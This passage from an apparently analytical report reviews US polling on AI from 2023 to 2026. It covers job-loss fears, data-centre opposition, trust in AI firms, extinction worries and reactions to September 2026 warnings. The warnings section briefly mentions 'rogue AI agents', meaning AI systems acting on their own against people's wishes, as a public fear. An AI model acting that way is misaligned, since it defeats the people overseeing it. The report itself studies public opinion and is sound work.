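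We would expect this from the climate studies. When a pollster names AI, respondents don't have to think of it themselves, and they can say they worry about it as well as about prices and wars. Competition for attention should mostly affect how often people think of AI between polls.

Limited attention could still have held concern down in one way, by causing people who were busy following the election or the wars in Ukraine and Gaza to miss AI news that would have worried them. The low awareness of DeepSeek fits this explanation. But crowding-out would then be just one more reason people didn't notice the advances, and the growing share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI is some evidence against it.

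Some of the competing problems may also have reminded people of AI. Someone worried about money has good reason to wonder whether AI could take their job, just as people thought more about unemployment during the pandemic. So inflation may not have drawn attention away from AI the way an election or a distant war did.

Climate change may not be the ideal comparison, though. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, after decades of news and argument. In 2023, most Americans had been thinking about AI for a few months at most. A newer worry could be easier to displace, and nobody appears to have run a similar before-and-after study on AI.

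### Where does AI rank among national problems?

Very few people name AI when Gallup asks an open question about the country's most important problem. In the first nine months of 2026, the technology category reached 1% only in April, August and September, according to Gallup (2026) and Gallup's later table. In September, 10% named immigration and 7% named war in the Middle East. Economic problems together came to 37% in May, up from 25% in February, including 15% for inflation or the cost of living (Gallup's May survey).

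This question limits how many problems people name. In the first seven months of 2026, the answers added up to between 133% and 140%, so people named at most about 1.4 problems each on average. AI's low figure shows that most people put other problems ahead of it, but not whether doing so makes them less worried about AI.

Only slightly more people choose AI when they can pick two priorities, as in Jain's poll for *The Argument*. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' top issues in October 2026.

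Concern about AI has moved separately from AI's rank among the problems people consider most important. Gallup's figure for perceived harm from AI rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026, yet the share naming technology as the most important problem never exceeded 1%. These rankings come from after the plateau, so they can't show whether AI slipped down the list while Pew's figure was flat. The Gallup measure would have been a poor guide anyway, because 1% of a 1,000-person sample is ten people, too few to tell whether the share naming AI had doubled or halved.

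People may rank AI low for reasons other than being too worried about other problems. In the discussion of the *Argument* poll, Jain and a colleague argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives. The poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI was already most used.

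### Could a saturated public have become more worried later?

Several measures of Americans' worry rose after 2023, including Gallup's figures on harm, which couldn't have happened if people had already reached the limit of their worry about AI. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

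The rankings give little sign that other problems had eased by then and left more room for AI, which is one possible defence of the finite-pool hypothesis. The share of people naming economic problems rose in the spring of 2026, and voters also had the Iran war to worry about. Under the hypothesis, these worries should have left less room for concern about AI.

Another defence is that a large enough shock can raise the limit. That may be true, but then saturation could explain any result, because any rise in concern could be put down to a higher limit. The explanation needs support from a separate measure of attention that stalled in 2023 and picked up again before concern did. Pew's awareness question shows almost the reverse. The share who had heard a lot about AI grew by seven points a year while concern was flat, then by only one point between June 2025 and February 2026. Pew had dropped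 a short introduction to the question by then, which may have affected the last figure but not the growth before it.

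## What moved concern when it rose again?

Growing expectations of job losses are the best-supported cause of the renewed rise in concern, though they probably don't explain all of it. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good grew by 11 points in Quinnipiac's polls and eight in Gallup's. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also grew in both. The most widely read warnings from AI company insiders came in September 2026, too late to have caused these increases.

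Most of what rose was people's forecasts. Pew's measure of general concern hardly moved.

### Forecasts worsened more than feelings did

The table sets the 2026 readings from Quinnipiac University, Gallup, Pew Research Center and YouGov's *AI* (2026) beside earlier answers to the same questions.

| % of US adults, unless stated | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | 44 (Apr) | 55 (Mar), 53 (Sep) |
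| More harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | – | 54 (Apr) | 64 (Mar) |
| Fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | – | 56 (Apr) | 70 (Mar) |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 24 (May 2023) | 21 (Apr) | 30 (Mar) |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 40 (May 2023) | 31 (May) | 39 (May) |
| Fewer US jobs within ten years (Gallup) | 75 (May 2023) | 73 (May) | 79 (May) |
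| Fewer US jobs within 20 years (Pew) | 64 (Aug 2024) | – | 71 (Jun) |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 52 (Aug 2023) | 50 (Jun) | 52 (Jun) |
| Feel "concerned" about advances in AI (YouGov) | 49 (Mar 2024) | 47 (Mar) | 47 (Mar–Apr) |

Chance can't explain the larger changes. If Quinnipiac's 2025 poll was about as big as its March 2026 one, the margin of error on a change between them is at most 4.7 points, and three of its measures rose by 10 to 14 points. The nine-point rise in workers' concern about their own jobs is also well outside its margin of about 5.3 points. But the 2026 figure of 30% is only six points above the 24% recorded in May 2023, just outside the 5.4-point margin for that comparison. Workers were probably slightly more worried about their own jobs in 2026 than in the months after ChatGPT came out.

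Part of the 11-point rise in expected harm to daily life came from undecided people making up their minds. Among those who gave a view, the "more harm" share rose by eight points, from 54% to 62%. Leaving out people without a view hardly changes the rise in the share expecting fewer jobs, which went from 60% to 74% of those with a view. Expectations about jobs therefore changed considerably more than expectations about daily life.

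In 2026, Gallup's harm figure returned almost exactly to its 2023 level but did not set a new high, whereas all three pollsters recorded their highest figures so far for job losses.

Oddly, Pew's figure didn't show this rise. This is probably because Pew asks how AI makes people feel, while Gallup and Quinnipiac ask what AI does or will do. YouGov, which gives people a list of feelings, didn't find a rise either. Pew's middle answer is a less likely explanation. It lets people become gloomier and still say they are equally concerned and excited, but Gallup also offers a middle answer, and the share choosing it fell from 57% to 52%.

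### The rise was over by March

Expectations of job losses were not yet rising in the first half of 2025. Gallup's figure in May was slightly lower than in 2023, and YouGov found in June that fewer workers expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. In its first reading that April, Quinnipiac University (2025) described Americans as having mixed feelings about AI and conflicting views of its effect on the job market.

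Concern had already risen by the time Quinnipiac polled again on 19–23 March 2026, and it seems to have changed little since. Quinnipiac University described its daily-harm figure of 53% in September as little changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel barely changed its view of AI's effect on the country between February–March and June–July. Two Economist/YouGov polls also suggest little change. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in February 45% expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy, and YouGov (2026) found 41% at the start of June.

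The main rise probably took place between the summer of 2025 and March 2026. Gallup surveys once a year and Pew waited nearly two years before repeating its question on jobs, so neither can date the rise more precisely. Events that began after March can't have started the rise, although they could have kept expectations from falling back.

### Job losses fit best, but not completely

Three pollsters using different wording and separate random samples all found a rise in the share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. No other possible explanation has that much support, and the timing matches the rise in concern. People who were more worried about jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in a May 2026 YouGov poll, which asked how worried they were about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on. Of the quarter who were very worried, 74% were pessimistic about AI's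 long-term effect on society, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who weren't worried at all.

This doesn't establish which came first. A person who dislikes AI for some other reason may readily agree that it will take jobs too.

Even if job worry does cause pessimism, the poll suggests that fear for one's own job had a fairly small effect. Quinnipiac's nine-point rise covers only people with jobs, about two-thirds of adults, so it represents about 6% of all adults. If all of them had gone from not worried at all to very worried, and their chance of being pessimistic had risen from 35% to 74%, national pessimism would have risen by 0.06 × 39 = 2.3 points, while Quinnipiac's measure of harm rose by eight points even after the correction for people without a view.

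Expectations about other people's jobs may matter more. In March, 70% of adults expected fewer jobs overall, while only 30% of workers were concerned about their own. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem readier to predict a tougher market "than to picture themselves on the losing end". But in Gallup's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by six points while the share seeing more harm than good in AI rose by eight, so people who newly expected job losses could account for at most six of the eight points. The rest could have come from people who already expected job losses and began to take them more seriously, a change that a yes-or-no question about job losses would not measure.

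There are two other reasons to doubt that worry about jobs alone explains the rise. Gallup's harm figure fell in 2024 but the share expecting fewer jobs did not, so the two don't have to move together. And the share expecting harm in education rose almost as much as the share expecting harm in daily life. A ten-point rise looks more like a general souring on AI than a reaction to the labour market alone, though some of it may have come from parents worried about their children's job prospects.

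The share of people who trust AI's information most or almost all of the time barely changed, from 22% in April 2025 to 21% in March 2026, so falling trust doesn't explain why concern rose again.

### Opposition to data centres grew later

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are unpopular. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 65% of adults opposed building one for AI in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs among their reasons, 64% water use and 41% noise. YouGov found at the start of June that 60% opposed a local data centre and 48% thought new ones were bad for the country.

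Higher bills are a visible cost, and they clearly reduce support for data centres. Draeger describes a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area. Support dropped to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. When respondents chose their greatest concern, 29% picked higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Draeger takes this to mean that bills outrank even jobs, but the options included blackouts, so the question seems to have been mostly about data centres and is a poor guide to what worries people about AI in general.

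The best evidence, from Annenberg's panel, counts against data centres as a cause of the wider rise in concern. Opposition to new data centres grew sharply between the panel's two interviews, but the same people's view of AI's effect on the country didn't become more negative. If anger about data centres easily spread to AI as a whole, that view should have worsened too. Electricity prices may still have mattered during the previous winter, before the first interview, but none of these polls measured opinion on data centres in 2025, so we can't check.

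### People were already suspicious of the companies

In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac has no earlier figure for that question, so we can't tell from its polling whether a growth in distrust contributed to the rise in concern.

A related question, put to respondents in both 2025 and 2026, was whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent "your interests". The share who said no rose from 37% to 47% by March 2026, while expected harm also rose. The share who said yes was 5% both times, and all of the increase in "no" answers came from people who had previously said they didn't know enough to answer. Among those with a view, the negative share barely changed, from 88% in 2025 to 90% in 2026.

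Other polls show little sign that trust collapsed. Pew found confidence in AI companies as low in 2026 as in 2024, though the parties had moved in opposite directions. In Gallup's polls, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. That was still higher than the 21% recorded in 2023, when about as many people as in the latest poll thought AI did more harm than good. Distrust may explain why Americans assume they won't share in AI's benefits. In YouGov's May poll, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains for everyone. That assumption would make a forecast of job losses more alarming, but people probably held it before concern rose again.

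### The warnings of September

Quinnipiac's September release begins with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", meaning AI systems that act on their own against people's wishes. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic with a public warning. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" before meeting the heads of several technology companies at the White House.

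In the poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. This can't be attributed to the warnings, because Quinnipiac's published trends contain no earlier reading for comparison. The closest earlier figure from another pollster was higher. WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) describes a YouGov poll in which at least three-quarters of voters in each party already thought that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. The two polls used different wording and samples, so comparing them doesn't show a rise or a fall.

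Polls on extinction in 2026 also vary too much with their wording to form a series:

- 22% agreed at the start of June that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed (YouGov)
- 27% of voters thought at about the same time that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain)
- 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI's growth in October (ABC News)

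The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a mid-September poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk.

YouGov's tracking question is more useful because it has a baseline. YouGov found that by September 2026 liberals had become much more afraid of extinction, while conservatives had hardly changed. If everyone else's views stayed the same, the national figure would have risen from 46% in 2023 to about 51%. This is an estimate, and a fall among moderates would lower it.

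Much of that increase may have come late. Earlier in 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That should include everyone who feared extinction from AI, which suggests that the figure for AI was not much above 41% at the time. People don't always answer so consistently, but the warnings could well have raised fear of extinction. Conservatives, however, were no more afraid than in 2023, perhaps partly because Trump dismissed the warnings.

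Later in September, YouGov published a poll and described concerns as "rising quickly" in the headline. Even so, the warnings don't appear to have changed expectations about everyday life. Quinnipiac's figure for expected harm in daily life was two points lower than in March. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is unlikely to have risen by more than about three points.

The share of people who think AI is developing too fast does not appear to have jumped in September either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that survey, 64% held this view, about the same as in polls earlier in the year.

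| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (voters) | January | 59 | 33 | 6 |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71 | 27 | 2 |
| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65 | 22 | 1 |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64 | 25 | 8 |

Pew's 63% in February fits the same pattern. The drop between YouGov's two polls is probably not real, because the first poll's answers add up to 100% with no one undecided, while 12% were undecided in the second. Excluding them, the later figure would be 74%. AP-NORC has no earlier figure of its own, so it could have missed an increase of a few points after the warnings.

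The warnings may have changed what people want done about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% thought they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. But neither poll repeated an earlier question, so they can't show whether opinion changed, and most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast months before Coxon resigned.

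When Quinnipiac asked poll respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, the less familiar danger that was in the headlines.

### Did people react to AI itself?

AI's continued improvement doesn't by itself explain why people came to expect more harm, because AI had also improved while concern was level. The new systems could have caused the rise only if they did something that earlier ones didn't.

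Half of adults told Quinnipiac in March that AI's progress was faster than they had expected, which is some evidence that people noticed it. But other answers suggest that most people still had a modest view of what AI can do. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 43% thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% thought it was about the same and 17% thought it was better.

People can fear for jobs without thinking AI is brilliant, though. An employer would need only a machine that matches a worker and is cheaper, and Gallup found more people rating AI about as good as a person at some tasks. Better AI may therefore have led people to expect more harm by making job losses more believable. This seems the most plausible role for new capabilities, but no published poll has tested it, for example by asking people who changed their minds about jobs which AI system or news changed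 them.

### What the rise implies for the earlier standstill

The share of people expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points in under a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public had seen the advances coming. People who had correctly foreseen both AI's progress and its consequences would have had little reason to change their forecast. It is still possible that the 2024 releases added little to what people already believed, and that something in late 2025 or early 2026 added more.

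Concern may still have levelled off because people didn't notice the advances, but this explanation needs refining. Awareness of AI hardly grew between June 2025 and February 2026, which was most of the period in which forecasts worsened. Many of the people who changed their minds must therefore have been following AI no more closely than before. They may have known about it for years and only recently connected it with jobs.

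Novelty fatigue explains the rise less well. If the public had tired of AI, it should have reacted weakly to later news, but expectations of job losses rose by as many points as concern did in Pew's surveys in 2022–23. The comparison is loose because the questions differ. Fatigue could still explain how people respond to product launches, if they saw job losses as a different kind of news.

Habituation allows fear to return after a harmful surprise, and a threat to jobs might count as one. But AI use grew quickly throughout the rise in concern, so any calming effect of using it was too weak to prevent the rise. Attention saturation doesn't explain the rise either, because a public already as worried as it could be would not have become more worried about work.

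This test gives more support to the explanation that opposite shifts in different groups cancelled out. On Pew's question, concern was still rising among younger adults and Democrats in June 2026, but falling concern among other groups hid the rise. Gallup's harm figure was flat between 2024 and 2025 even though it rose nine points among under-30s, so it must have fallen slightly among older adults. A year later, negative views had grown in every age group and the national figure had risen, so the shifts no longer seemed to offset each other.
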